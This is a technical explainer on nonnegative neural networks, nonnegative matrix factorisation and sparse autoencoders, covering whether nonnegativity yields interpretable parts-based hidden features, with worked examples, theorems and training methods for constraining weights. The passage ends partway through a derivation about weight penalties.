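# Nonnegative neural networks: are their hidden features interpretable, and do they stay trustworthy when reconstruction is imperfect?

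## What is a nonnegative neural network, and what is its hidden layer supposed to show?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another list in stages called layers. In a nonnegative neural network, some of the numbers must be zero or greater.

People impose this restriction mostly to make the network easier to interpret. An ordinary network adds some quantities and subtracts others, and the cancellations make it hard to tell what any single unit contributes. The argument is that if the network can only add, each hidden unit should learn to represent a part that the input really contains, such as a pen stroke in a handwritten digit, a nose in a face, or a topic in a document.

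Authors differ over which numbers in the network must be nonnegative. In *Fixed points of nonnegative neural networks*, Piotrowski, Cavalcante and Gabor (2021) apply the name to any network that maps nonnegative vectors to nonnegative vectors, and they treat nonnegative weights as a further condition. Others require the weights, or the activity of the hidden units, to be nonnegative. The difference matters for the argument about parts, so it helps to describe the pieces of a network first.

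### One small image, in and out

A layer takes a vector $x$ and computes $\sigma(Wx+b)$. The matrix $W$ holds the weights, one for each connection between an entry of $x$ and a unit of the layer, and the vector $b$ holds the biases, one per unit. The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each entry of $Wx+b$ separately. A common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive entries and replaces negative ones with zero. The results are the layer's activations. A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output.

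An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. The encoder computes the hidden activations, which together are called the code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the code. In the simplest case, the decoder multiplies each hidden unit's activation by a fixed pattern for that unit and adds up the results. These patterns are the columns of the decoder's weight matrix, and together they are called the dictionary.

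Take an image of four pixels, with brightness 3 and 0 in the top row and 5 and 2 in the bottom row, so that $x=(3,0,5,2)$. Suppose the encoder has two hidden units, with no biases. One has a weight of 1 from the top-left pixel and 0 from the others; the other has a weight of 1 from the bottom-right pixel and 0 from the others. The code is then $(3,2)$. In the decoder, let the first unit's pattern be a vertical stroke down the left side, $(1,0,1,0)$, and the second unit's a horizontal stroke along the bottom, $(0,0,1,1)$. The output is

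$$3\,(1,0,1,0)+2\,(0,0,1,1)=(3,0,5,2),$$

which is the image again. The code has a plain reading: a vertical stroke of strength 3 and a horizontal stroke of strength 2. Somebody who saw only the code and the dictionary could draw the picture.

These weights are made up to keep the arithmetic simple. A real autoencoder starts from random weights and adjusts them over many images to reduce the difference between input and output. Nothing in this procedure requires the hidden units to represent strokes, so the main question is whether they learn to do so anyway.

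### Where the restriction can sit

A network can have nonnegative inputs and outputs, nonnegative weights or nonnegative activations, and one of these does not guarantee another. Pixel brightnesses and word counts are already nonnegative, and a ReLU makes the hidden activations nonnegative without any further constraint. Weights have to be constrained deliberately, because ordinary training lets them take either sign.

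For reading the hidden layer, what counts is the decoder. Hidden unit $j$ contributes its activation times its weight, $h_j w_{ij}$, to pixel $i$, and this product is negative whenever exactly one of the two factors is. Consider an L-shaped image, $(2,0,2,2)$, and a dictionary that allows negative entries. The decoder could produce the L as

$$2\,(1,1,1,1)+2\,(0,-1,0,0).$$

Both activations are positive. Yet the unit for a full square is active on a picture that has no full square in it, and the other unit does nothing except rub out a corner. Moving the minus sign from the dictionary into the code gives the same trouble. Only a nonnegative code combined with a nonnegative dictionary rules out all subtraction between units. (Strictly, the decoder's biases must not be negative either, since a negative bias subtracts the same fixed pattern from every output.)

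The encoder's weights may have any sign. *A Variational Autoencoder for Probabilistic Non-Negative Matrix Factorisation* (2019) requires only that an autoencoder performing this factorisation have nonnegative hidden activations, nonnegative final weights, and no activation function at the output.

The main families compare as follows.

| Family | Inputs and outputs | Hidden activations (code) | Decoder weights (dictionary) | Can one unit cancel another? |
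|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) | zero or more | zero or more | zero or more | no |
| Autoencoder with nonnegative weights | usually zero or more | usually zero or more | zero or more, or nearly so | no, or barely |
| Ordinary ReLU network | either sign | zero or more | either sign | yes |
| Sparse autoencoder on a model's activations | either sign | zero or more | either sign | yes |

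The second row includes "nearly so" because some of these networks only discourage negative weights. *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui, 2016) adds a penalty to the training cost that grows with the square of each negative weight and is zero for positive ones, so some small negative weights can remain. The penalty applies to the encoder and decoder weights but not to the biases. The network uses a logistic sigmoid, which keeps every hidden activation between 0 and 1.

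Calling a network "nonnegative" doesn't reliably indicate that it cannot subtract. *A Neural Network Alternative to Non-Negative Audio Models* (2016) describes what it calls a non-negative autoencoder for sound spectrograms. Its code and output are nonnegative, but its weights may have either sign, so by the test above it can subtract.

The last row of the table is where most current interest lies. A sparse autoencoder is one in which only a few hidden units are active for any given input. Older ones learned from raw data such as images. The current kind takes as its input the activations of another network, typically a language model, and researchers use it to look for readable features inside that model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this line of research, trace the method directly to decades of earlier work on sparse coding and dictionary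 learning. The architecture is the one described above, usually with many more hidden units than input numbers. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes it as

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}},$$

with the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ as the dictionary. According to *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), the usual choice for $\sigma$ is a ReLU, precisely in order to make the code nonnegative. Nothing restrains the signs in $W_{\text{dec}}$, and nothing sensibly could: a language model's activations are often negative, and sums of nonnegative patterns never reach a negative number.

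*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) meets the same obstacle in matrix factorisation. It factorises the internal activations of language models with semi-NMF, a variant in which the code must be nonnegative but the dictionary may have either sign. The paper describes the result as a parts-based decomposition that rebuilds the activations additively. No pattern is ever subtracted, but two patterns with entries of opposite sign can still cancel, as the full square and the corner eraser did, so "additive" is a weaker claim here than it is for NMF.

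### Matrix factorisation and the 1999 faces

NMF is the strict case, and the claim about parts owes its fame to it. Put the data in a matrix $X$ with one column per input. NMF looks for a dictionary $W$, with one column per pattern, and a matrix of codes $H$, with one column per input, that solve

$$\min_{W,\,H}\ \lVert X-WH\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad W\ge 0,\ H\ge 0.$$

The squared norm is the sum of the squared entries of $X-WH$, and the constraints apply to every entry of $W$ and $H$. For a single input $x$, the approximation is $x\approx Wh$, where $Wh$ is what the decoder computed in the four-pixel example.

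In *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Lee and Seung solve the problem by repeated multiplication. Each step multiplies every entry of $H$ by the matching entry of $W^{\top}X$ divided by that of $W^{\top}WH$, then updates $W$ analogously. These multipliers are never negative, so positive entries never become negative. Lee and Seung proved that the error never rises between steps. They also warn that the problem is convex in $W$ alone and in $H$ alone but not in both together, so an algorithm can only be expected to find a local optimum, and runs from different starting points may end with different dictionaries.

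NMF has no encoder, so finding the code for a new image requires solving a new optimisation problem, whereas an autoencoder computes the code in a single pass. The two methods are therefore related but not equivalent. *On the Relation Between Autoencoders and Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Egendal, Brøndum and colleagues, 2024) shows that the simplest autoencoder, with nonnegative weights, no biases and no activation functions, coincides with convex NMF, a restricted version in which every dictionary pattern must be a nonnegative mixture of the data columns. The match requires each input to the autoencoder to be one feature measured across all samples, instead of one sample with all its features. In a simulated example with two known patterns, unrestricted NMF reached a reconstruction error of 12.95 and the autoencoder 13.64.

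The face experiment comes from Lee and Seung (1999), in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*. They used three methods to represent 2,429 images of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels, with a dictionary of 49 patterns per method. All three methods factorise the same matrix and differ only in their constraints on $W$ and $H$.

Vector quantisation allows one active pattern per face, so every code is a single 1 among zeros. Its dictionary consisted of 49 whole-face prototypes. Principal component analysis requires the patterns to be at right angles to one another and lets both patterns and codes take either sign. It produced the "eigenfaces", some of which look like distorted whole faces and many of which resemble nothing recognisable, because they represent a face by partly cancelling one another. NMF produced small local patterns that showed several versions of mouths,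 noses and other facial parts, in different positions and shapes. Most entries in its dictionary and codes were zero, so any one face used only some of the parts.

Vector quantisation never subtracts either, since its prototypes are averages of nonnegative images and its codes are zeros and ones, but it still produces whole faces. So a ban on subtraction does not seem to be enough on its own. Splitting a face into parts is useful only if the method can also combine several patterns in one image.

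To produce the published faces, Lee and Seung maximised a likelihood that treats each pixel as a random count around the value in $WH$, but they report that the squared error above gives similar results. They also applied the method to encyclopedia articles, using word counts in place of pixels and 200 patterns. The method represented the entry on the United States Constitution as a sum of patterns, including one containing "supreme" and "court" and another containing "president" and "congress".

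This is suggestive but fairly thin evidence that hidden units are readable, because it rests on looking at the patterns and recognising parts such as noses. Lee and Seung say that nonnegativity may not be enough on its own and that success on these faces does not imply success on every database. On some other face collections, NMF finds no parts at all.

### What a good reconstruction leaves open

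With fewer patterns than pixels, the reconstruction $x\approx Wh$ is nearly always inexact and leaves out part of the input. Piotrowski and colleagues remark that a nonnegativity constraint severely restricts an autoencoder's ability to reconstruct its inputs perfectly.

The residual is the input minus its reconstruction. If we add a faint spot to the top-right corner of the four-pixel image, making it $(3,1,5,2)$, the encoder still gives $(3,2)$ and the decoder still gives $(3,0,5,2)$, so the residual is $(0,1,0,0)$. The reconstruction error is the size of the residual, usually the mean of its squared entries, which here is 0.25. Whether an error is large depends on how much the data vary, so researchers often report the variance explained instead. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how language models develop during training, computes it as one minus the mean squared reconstruction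 error divided by the variance of the data. If the error averaged 0.25 over a collection of images whose variance was 2.5, the reconstruction would explain 90% of the variance.

When the same network receives a plain grey square, $(2,2,2,2)$, its code is $(2,2)$, which reads as a vertical stroke and a horizontal stroke of equal strength. The reconstruction is $(2,0,4,2)$ and the residual is $(0,2,-2,0)$. A residual can be negative even when everything else is nonnegative, because a sum of parts can overshoot. The best-fitting nonnegative code with this dictionary is $(4/3,\,4/3)$, which still includes both strokes, so a better encoder would not stop the network from reporting strokes in a picture that was drawn without them.

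In that example, anyone can still say what each hidden unit stands for, but the code no longer matches the image. A feature is interpretable if a person can state its meaning and use that meaning to predict when it will be active. A code is faithful if it matches what is in the input, with no part missing or invented. The faint spot was a missing part and the grey square led to invented ones, but the dictionary stayed readable throughout. Conversely, principal component analysis with as many patterns as pixels reconstructs every face exactly, but this doesn't make an eigenface easier to name.

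We can check a code against a four-pixel picture, but nobody knows the true parts of a language model's activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) gives reason not to treat high reconstruction or interpretability scores as a substitute for that check. On synthetic data with known features, three of the four sparse autoencoder designs tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. On real activations, the paper compares fully trained sparse autoencoders with versions whose dictionary patterns or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained ones.

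## Why would a ban on subtraction produce parts?

Lee and Seung found parts in their face images but did not prove that nonnegativity must produce them. The usual explanation starts with the fact that if every pattern can only add brightness, no pattern can remove excess brightness added by another.

### Ink that nothing can remove

The two strokes in the four-pixel example are the vertical $p=(1,0,1,0)$ and the horizontal $q=(0,0,1,1)$. Added together, they make an L, $\ell=(1,0,2,1)$, which is brightest where they overlap. Suppose a collection contains some images of $p$ alone, some of $q$ alone and some of both.

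A decoder that can subtract can rebuild all of these images from the dictionary $\{\ell, q\}$, because $p=\ell-q$. One hidden unit then stands for a whole L and is active on pictures that contain no L. Without subtraction, this dictionary cannot rebuild $p$ exactly. Using $\ell$ at strength $t$ on a picture of $p$ puts brightness $t$ into the bottom-right pixel, which should be empty. Adding other patterns can only make that pixel brighter, so the squared error is at least $t^2$. The best approximation is half an L, $(0.5,0,1,0.5)$, with a total squared error of 0.5.

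The same holds for any nonnegative code and dictionary. A sum of nonnegative terms is at least as large as each of its terms, so an exact reconstruction requires

$$h_j w_{ij}\le x_i\quad\text{for every pixel } i.$$

Unit $j$ can therefore be active only on images that have some brightness everywhere its pattern does, and the pixel that is darkest relative to the pattern's weight there limits how active the unit can be. A shadow anywhere on a face limits a pattern that covers the whole face, but a pattern that covers only the nose depends on fewer pixels, so it can help reconstruct many more faces.

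For the stroke collection, limiting the dictionary to two patterns forces each pattern to be one of the strokes, up to scale. Drawing $q$ alone requires a pattern with ink in the bottom-right pixel and none in the top row. Drawing $p$ alone requires a pattern with ink in the top-left pixel and none in the bottom-right. Those two patterns fill the dictionary, and neither can help draw the other's picture because it would add ink where that picture has none.

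But if every image contained both strokes at equal strength, the single pattern $\ell$ would rebuild the whole collection exactly. So the argument shows only that a ban on subtraction favours sets of pixels that brighten together, and whether a person would call such a set a part depends on the data. The argument also requires that several patterns can combine to rebuild an image. Vector quantisation uses only one prototype per image, so its prototypes remained whole faces.

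This reasoning holds only if both the code and the dictionary are nonnegative. In a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model's activations, only the code is nonnegative, so any benefit of nonnegativity has to come from the code.

### Where the zeros come from

Lee and Seung's dictionary and codes were mostly zeros, although nothing in the NMF objective rewards a zero. The zeros come from the edge of the permitted region. Fix the dictionary and choose the code $h\ge 0$ that minimises $\tfrac12\lVert x-Wh\rVert^2$. Write $r=x-Wh$ for the residual and $w_j$ for the pattern of unit $j$. The derivative of the error with respect to $h_j$ is $-w_j^{\top}r$, and at the minimum every unit satisfies one of two conditions:

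$$h_j>0 \ \text{ and }\ w_j^{\top}r=0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad h_j=0\ \text{ and }\ w_j^{\top}r\le 0.$$

An active unit has nothing left to gain from moving up or down. At an inactive unit, the error may well fall if the activation goes below zero, but the constraint forbids that, so the activation stops at exactly zero. Solving for one activation while holding the others still gives

$$h_j=\max\Bigl(0,\ \frac{w_j^{\top}x-\sum_{k\ne j}w_j^{\top}w_k\,h_k}{\lVert w_j\rVert^2}\Bigr).$$

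In the half-L compromise, $\ell$ has activation 0.5. The formula for $q$ gives $(1-3\times 0.5)/2=-0.25$, which the constraint raises to 0. Without the constraint, $\ell$ and $q$ would have activations $1$ and $-1$. The constraint makes an activation exactly zero for a whole range of images, which would otherwise happen only by coincidence. When the patterns are nonnegative too, every product $w_j^{\top}w_k$ is at least zero, so units with overlapping patterns can only lower each other's activations.

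The dictionary obeys the same condition. Entry $w_{ij}$ sits at zero if increasing it would raise the error, which happens when the reconstruction already overshoots pixel $i$ across the images that use unit $j$, weighting each image by that unit's activation. This is how a pattern loses pixels during fitting. (Under Lee and Seung's multiplicative updates, the entries shrink towards zero without quite arriving.)

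### A code that no longer rotates freely

There is another reason why the hidden units of an unconstrained linear model are hard to read. If $X=WH$, then for any invertible matrix $B$

$$X=(WB)(B^{-1}H),$$

so a different dictionary with different codes gives the same reconstruction, as Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, note in explaining why factorisation needs further constraints. If $B$ is a rotation, even the total squared activation stays the same. Nothing in the data then favours a unit for the vertical stroke over a unit for some blend of strokes.

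Rotation leaves the parts intact but spreads each of them over several units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) argues that when each unit in a trained network responds to several functions, those functions can still be cleanly separate but lie at an angle to the units. But someone who reads the hidden layer one unit at a time won't see the parts.

Nonnegativity removes much of the freedom to rotate the code. Rotating $(3,2)$ by ten degrees gives roughly $(2.6,\,2.5)$, which is still permitted, but rotating $(0,2)$ by the same amount gives roughly $(-0.35,\,1.97)$, which has a forbidden negative entry. The code $(3,0)$ rules out a small rotation in the other direction for the same reason. Images that contain one stroke without the other therefore prevent these rotations, while images that contain both allow small ones. The zeros from the boundary thus restrict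 rotation as well as keeping the code short.

Even with nonnegative codes, the units can always be reordered, and a unit can be rescaled if the decoder compensates. *Convex Efficient Coding* proves that if the codes spread widely enough, the only rotations or reflections that keep them nonnegative are reorderings. Dorrell and colleagues illustrate this with two units that each respond to a limited range of positions along a line. The pair satisfies the condition when the two ranges are well apart, but if they overlap heavily, a rotation produces a different pair of nonnegative responses with the same similarities between inputs.

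### Energy favours one factor per unit

Nonnegativity rules out some codes but does not determine which of the remaining ones a network should use. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) adds a second constraint, choosing the nonnegative code that carries the information with the least energy, measured as the average sum of squared activations. Both constraints come from neuroscience, since a neuron's firing rate cannot be negative and firing consumes energy, but the mathematics applies equally to artificial units.

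The theory concerns factors, quantities that vary from input to input, such as the strength of each stroke. Its basic theorem assumes $k$ independent factors $e_1,\dots,e_k$, each with mean 0, variance $\sigma^2$ and a range from $-a$ to $a$. (A stroke strength between 0 and 2 fits once we subtract its mean.) The code is linear in the factors,

$$z=Me+b,\qquad z\ge 0,$$

and its total variance must equal a nonzero constant $C$, because otherwise the cheapest code would be all zeros. The theorem says that in every minimum-energy code, each row of $M$ has at most one nonzero entry. In other words, each unit depends on at most one factor.

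The proof is short. A unit's average squared activation is its variance plus its squared mean, and since the factors have mean zero, its mean is its bias $b_j$. The bias must be large enough to keep the unit at zero or above in the worst case. Independent factors can all reach their worst values at once, so the smallest allowed bias is $a\sum_k |M_{jk}|$. Squaring that sum produces cross terms, and the total energy comes to

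$$\Bigl(1+\frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\Bigr)C\;+\;a^2\sum_j\sum_{k\neq l}|M_{jk}|\,|M_{jl}|.$$

The left-hand term is the same for every code. The right-hand term is zero if no unit mixes factors and positive otherwise.

A two-factor example shows this. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be uniform on the square from $-1$ to $1$, so each has variance $1/3$. With one factor per unit, the units are $x_1+1$ and $x_2+1$. Their variances sum to $2/3$ and their squared biases to 2, for an energy of 2.67. After a 45-degree rotation, the units carry $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$. Each can fall to $-\sqrt2$, so each needs a bias of $\sqrt2$. The variances still sum to $2/3$, but the squared biases now sum to 4, so the energy rises to 4.67. The formula gives the same total, with $4\times 2/3=2.67$ from its left-hand term and 2 from the cross terms.

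Whittington and colleagues argue that sparsity doesn't explain this separation, even though ReLU units are often zero. The same example supports them. If we drop nonnegativity and the biases, and instead penalise the average absolute activation, which is the standard sparsity penalty, the penalty is 1 for separate units and about 0.94 for rotated units. Sparsity alone therefore slightly favours the mixture. In Whittington and colleagues' simulations, sparsity penalties of various strengths also failed to separate the factors. However, if exactly one of several categories is present in each input, a sparsity penalty does separate the categories, and so do nonnegativity and an energy penalty.

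### Data that arrive already mixed

An autoencoder receives inputs that combine the factors, not the factors themselves. Another theorem by Whittington and colleagues covers this case. The inputs are $x=De$, and a linear decoder must recover them exactly from $z$. The columns of $D$, one pattern per factor, must be perpendicular and of equal length, and the sum of squared decoder weights is fixed. In the minimum-energy code, each unit again represents one factor, and now every factor has at least one unit. The decoder's weights can be positive or negative, so the theorem applies to a nonnegative code with a signed dictionary, which the argument about ink could not cover.

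The ban produces parts only for codes that are linear in the factors. The published theorem lacked that condition, and Whittington and colleagues corrected it after Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof. They also give a counterexample to their original claim. Each of the two rotated quantities from the example above gets a pair of ReLU units, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, and the decoder recovers the quantity by subtracting one unit from the other. No unit needs a bias, every unit mixes both factors, and the energy is $2/3$, half that of the best linear code with the same decoder norm ($4/3$).

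This is a serious gap, because a ReLU network can do that. The energy saving comes from splitting rather than mixing, since pairs of ReLU units for $x_1$ and $x_2$ themselves would also have an energy of $2/3$, as would pairs at any other angle. Once the network can split, energy no longer distinguishes a readable code from a rotated one.

Parts that are usually absent may escape the problem. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues work out when a single variable $I\ge 0$ should split into such a pair. One kind of unit is enough if

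$$\Pr(I=0)>\frac{\langle I\rangle^2}{\langle I^2\rangle},$$

where the angle brackets denote averages. For a stroke whose strength is uniform between 0 and 1 when it appears, the threshold works out at $3/7$: splitting stops paying once the stroke is missing from more than about 43% of images. Many plausible parts are rarer than that. The result treats one variable at a time, however, so it doesn't prove that a ReLU network would keep two rare parts separate.

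### Range matters more than independence

In the two-factor example, the rotated units had a higher penalty because both factors could reach their extremes together. The comparison reverses if the factors are confined to the diamond $|x_1|+|x_2|\le 1$, where one factor must be at its midpoint whenever the other is at an extreme. Each factor still runs from $-1$ to $1$, but its variance is now $1/6$. Separate units need biases of 1 as before, so their penalty is $1/3+2=2.33$. The rotated quantities only go down to $-1/\sqrt2$, so their squared biases sum to 1 and their penalty is $1/3+1=1.33$.

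The factors in the diamond are dependent, but dependence alone doesn't favor mixing. If 90% of inputs come from the diamond and 10% from the full square, the factors are still strongly dependent, but the penalty is 2.37 for separate units and 4.37 for rotated ones. The bias has to cover the worst case however rarely it occurs, so a few inputs near the corners are enough to make the penalty for mixing high.

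Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, turned this into an exact condition. They consider a linear autoencoder with nonnegative activations and perfect reconstruction that minimises the energy of its activations plus a penalty on its squared weights. Let $\bar s_j$ be factor $j$ with its mean removed, and flip its sign if necessary so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The optimal units each carry one factor if and only if every weight vector $w$ that mixes two or more factors satisfies

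$$\bigl(\min w^{\top}\bar s\bigr)^2+\sum_{j\ne k}w_jw_k\langle\bar s_j\bar s_k\rangle\;>\;\sum_j\bigl(w_j\min\bar s_j\bigr)^2.$$

The left side is the squared bias of a mixed unit, adjusted for correlations between factors. The right side contains the squared biases of the separate units that could replace it. The strength of the weight penalty appears on neither side.

The worked example passes this test. The two factors are uncorrelated in both the square and the diamond, and every minimum is $-1$, so the right-hand side is $w_1^2+w_2^2$ in both cases. The left-hand side is $(|w_1|+|w_2|)^2$ for the square and $\max(w_1^2, w_2^2)$ for the diamond. When both weights are nonzero, the square's value is larger than the right-hand side and the diamond's is smaller. The theorem also requires more units than factors, but adding a third unit that stays at zero meets this requirement without changing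 any of the costs.

Dorrell and colleagues give an equivalent geometric test, which is whether the region spanned by the data encloses an ellipse computed from the factors' minima and correlations. Here the ellipse is the unit circle, which lies inside the square but contains the diamond. The data can lose some of the square's corners and still pass the test. Trimming the square to $|x_1|+|x_2|\le c$ keeps the circle enclosed as long as $c\ge\sqrt2$, and trimming to $c=\sqrt2$ removes about 17% of the square's area.

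Statistical dependence still matters somewhat, because correlations appear in the inequality, but a corollary shows that they can't change whether units separate if every combination of extreme values occurs. In numerical tests on many generated datasets, Dorrell and colleagues found that the inequality predicted which datasets led to separate units, while a standard measure of statistical dependence did not. In one dataset, removing a single point turned separate units into mixed ones.

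They also used the condition to explain why, in recordings from rodents, the codes for position and reward are sometimes mixed and sometimes separate. Their model was a linear recurrent network that had to output its position and its displacement from a reward. When rewards were in one of two fixed places in every simulated room, units mixed the two quantities. When rewards appeared in random places in even some of the rooms, the units stayed separate, although position and reward remained correlated overall.

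Someone labeling hidden units can mistake a unit that encodes one factor for a mixed one if they haven't measured that factor. In a related simulation, the network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination, and each unit encoded one object. An observer who knew about only two of the objects would have classed the units for the third as mixtures of those two.

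Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove a comparable result for classifiers in *Complete or Sparse*. They assume that the factors are nonnegative and exponentially distributed, with rates that depend on the class, and that the network has exactly as many units as factors. Nonnegative activations, an energy penalty and a fixed variance within each class then force each unit to carry one factor. They trained matching encoders with linear or ReLU outputs on these factors and on factors that lie on a sphere. All the encoders recovered the factors up to a linear mixture, but only the ReLU encoder trained on the exponential factors settled, slowly, on one factor per unit. The ReLU encoder's failure on the sphere fits the account above, because a sphere has no corners. A unit needs the same bias whichever direction it encodes, so no set of directions has a lower energy penalty than another.

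### What the argument assumes

All of this assumes that the data are sums. If one object hides another, or if a factor moves something in an image rather than brightening it, there may be no nonnegative dictionary of parts to find. Whittington and colleagues' condition that the patterns be at right angles is even stricter for images, because two nonnegative patterns are at right angles only if they share no pixels. The two strokes don't meet this condition. *Convex Efficient Coding* replaces it with an exact condition for any linearly independent patterns. In that setting, the weight penalty encourages the codes of similar patterns to align, which can mix factors that would otherwise separate, but the penalty can also separate factors that would otherwise mix.

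The preference for one factor per unit also depends on a penalty that plain NMF does not have. Penalising the activations alone is not enough, because a network could keep halving them and doubling the decoder weights without changing the reconstruction. The decoder weights therefore need a limit or a penalty too. The form of the activation penalty matters less. Dorrell and colleagues show that when the factors occur in a full range of combinations, separate units are best for any penalty that raises activations to a power above 1. If the penalty is the plain sum of activations, as in many sparse autoencoders, their proof guarantees only that splitting a mixed unit does not increase it. Separate units still have the lower penalty in the two-factor example, at 2 against 2.83, but in other cases mixed units can tie with them.

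Finally, the ranges have to be suitable, and the code has to preserve them. The result depends on extreme inputs because it requires perfect reconstruction of every input, including very rare ones. Dorrell and colleagues relaxed that requirement in a test with four data points at the corners of a square, one of which occurred only 1% of the time. With a heavy penalty on reconstruction error, the autoencoder reproduced all four points and kept the factors separate. With a lighter penalty, it reconstructed the rare corner imperfectly, which used less energy, and mixed the factors.

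## How are networks made nonnegative, and what did their hidden units look like?

Ordinary training moves each weight in whichever direction lowers the loss, which eventually makes many weights negative. Between 2010 and 2018, a few research groups changed the training procedure to prevent this and then drew the hidden units' weights as pictures. They used these pictures to extend the claim about parts from matrix factorisation to neural networks. Their motive was the one already described. Zurada (2014), in *Towards Better Understanding of Data*, attributed the opacity of ordinary networks partly to terms that cancel inside them.

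### Clipping and decay

The simplest method takes an ordinary training step and then replaces any negative weight with zero:

$$w\leftarrow\max\Bigl(0,\;w-\eta\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w}\Bigr),$$

where $J$ is the cost and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If a weight of 0.02 receives a step of $-0.05$, it lands at $-0.03$ and clipping returns it to 0. A later step of $+0.01$ can revive it. (In Lee and Seung's multiplicative updates, a weight that is exactly zero stays there, because zero times anything is zero.)

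*Deep in the Bowel* applies this rule at every training iteration to a network that predicts the chemicals in a person's gut from the bacteria living there, and reports that clipping improved both fit and sparsity. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) also clips after every update, but it first centres each layer's inputs around zero. The network can therefore still subtract with nonnegative weights, because a below-average input becomes negative and lowers a unit's activity.

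Lemme, Reinhart and Steil (2010), in *Efficient online learning of a non-negative sparse autoencoder*, used a more general rule. Their autoencoder has "tied" weights, meaning that one matrix serves for both encoding and decoding:

$$\hat x=W^{\top}f(Wx).$$

The pixels that activate a hidden unit are then the same pixels it adds to in the output, so a single picture describes both. The function $f$ is a logistic sigmoid, which keeps activations between 0 and 1. The output is a weighted sum of these activations, so if $W$ has no negative entries, no unit can cancel another's contribution.

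Training takes one image at a time and starts with a provisional weight,

$$\tilde w_{ij}=w_{ij}+\eta\,(x_i-\hat x_i)\,h_j,$$

which strengthens the link between an active unit and a pixel that came out too dark. The weight then decays by an amount that depends on its sign:

$$d(\tilde w)=\begin{cases}-\alpha\,\tilde w & \text{if }\tilde w<0,\\ -\beta\,\tilde w & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Lemme and colleagues set $\beta=0$, so positive weights do not decay. A negative weight ends the step at $(1-\alpha)\tilde w$, so $\alpha=1$ is the same as clipping. Setting $\alpha=0.1$ removes only a tenth of a negative value at each step, but it still keeps negative weights small because the decay repeats at every image. If every image pushes a weight down by a small training step $\delta$, the weight settles where $w=0.9\,(w-\delta)$, which gives $w=-9\delta$.

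When both the pixels and the encoder weights are nonnegative, the weighted sum reaching a hidden unit can't fall below zero. The sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so without a bias every unit would be at least half active on every image. A negative bias is needed to lower these activations. Lemme and colleagues start it at $-3$, where the sigmoid gives about 0.05, and then adjust each unit's slope and bias to bring its average activation towards 0.2. The negative bias doesn't weaken the argument about parts, because an encoder bias only sets the threshold at which a unit becomes active.

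### Penalising only the negative weights

The other common method leaves the training step alone and adds a term to the cost:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{i,j}f(w_{ij}),\qquad f(w)=\begin{cases}w^2 & \text{if }w<0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Parts-based Representations with Nonnegative Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, applied the constraint to a probabilistic relative of the autoencoder. A restricted Boltzmann machine has a layer of visible units, here the pixels, and a layer of hidden units, each of which is on or off. One weight matrix determines the probabilities in both directions:

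$$p(h_k=1\mid v)=\sigma\Bigl(b_k+\sum_n w_{nk}v_n\Bigr),\qquad p(v_n=1\mid h)=\sigma\Bigl(a_n+\sum_k w_{nk}h_k\Bigr).$$

Ordinary training raises the probability that the machine assigns to the data. Nguyen and colleagues subtract the penalty from the logarithm of that probability, so each update also moves every negative weight towards zero in proportion to its size.

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues put the same penalty into an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder have separate weights. Their full cost is

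$$\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^{m}\tfrac12\bigl\lVert\hat x^{(r)}-x^{(r)}\bigr\rVert^2+\beta\sum_jD(p,\hat p_j)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum f(w).$$

The middle term encourages sparse codes. Its $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, which grows as unit $j$'s average activation $\hat p_j$ departs from a small target $p$. The experiments used $p=0.05$, $\beta=3$ and $\alpha=0.003$. The output layer has a sigmoid, so the parts' contributions add up before the sigmoid rather than in the pixels themselves. A unit with nonnegative decoder weights still cannot darken any pixel.

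A quadratic penalty on negative weights does not fully eliminate them. Suppose lowering a weight would reduce the rest of the cost at a rate $g$. The penalty increases the cost at a rate of $\alpha|w|$, which is zero at $w=0$, so the weight falls below zero until the two rates balance at $w=-g/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.003$, that is $-333g$. Ayinde and Zurada (2018), in *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data*, examined the weights of Hosseini-Asl and colleagues' network and found that many were still negative, mostly by small amounts.

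Their remedy adds a penalty on the absolute value of each negative weight. Such a penalty has a constant slope $\alpha_1$, which would hold a weight at exactly zero whenever $g\le\alpha_1$. But the absolute value has a corner at zero that can upset the optimiser, so they rounded it off, replacing $|w|$ with $w^2/2\kappa+\kappa/2$ for $|w|\le\kappa$. With their settings ($\alpha_1=0.0003$, $\alpha_2=0.003$ for the quadratic part, $\kappa=0.1$), the slope for a weight between $-0.1$ and 0 is

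$$\frac{0.0003}{0.1}\,w+0.003\,w=0.006\,w.$$

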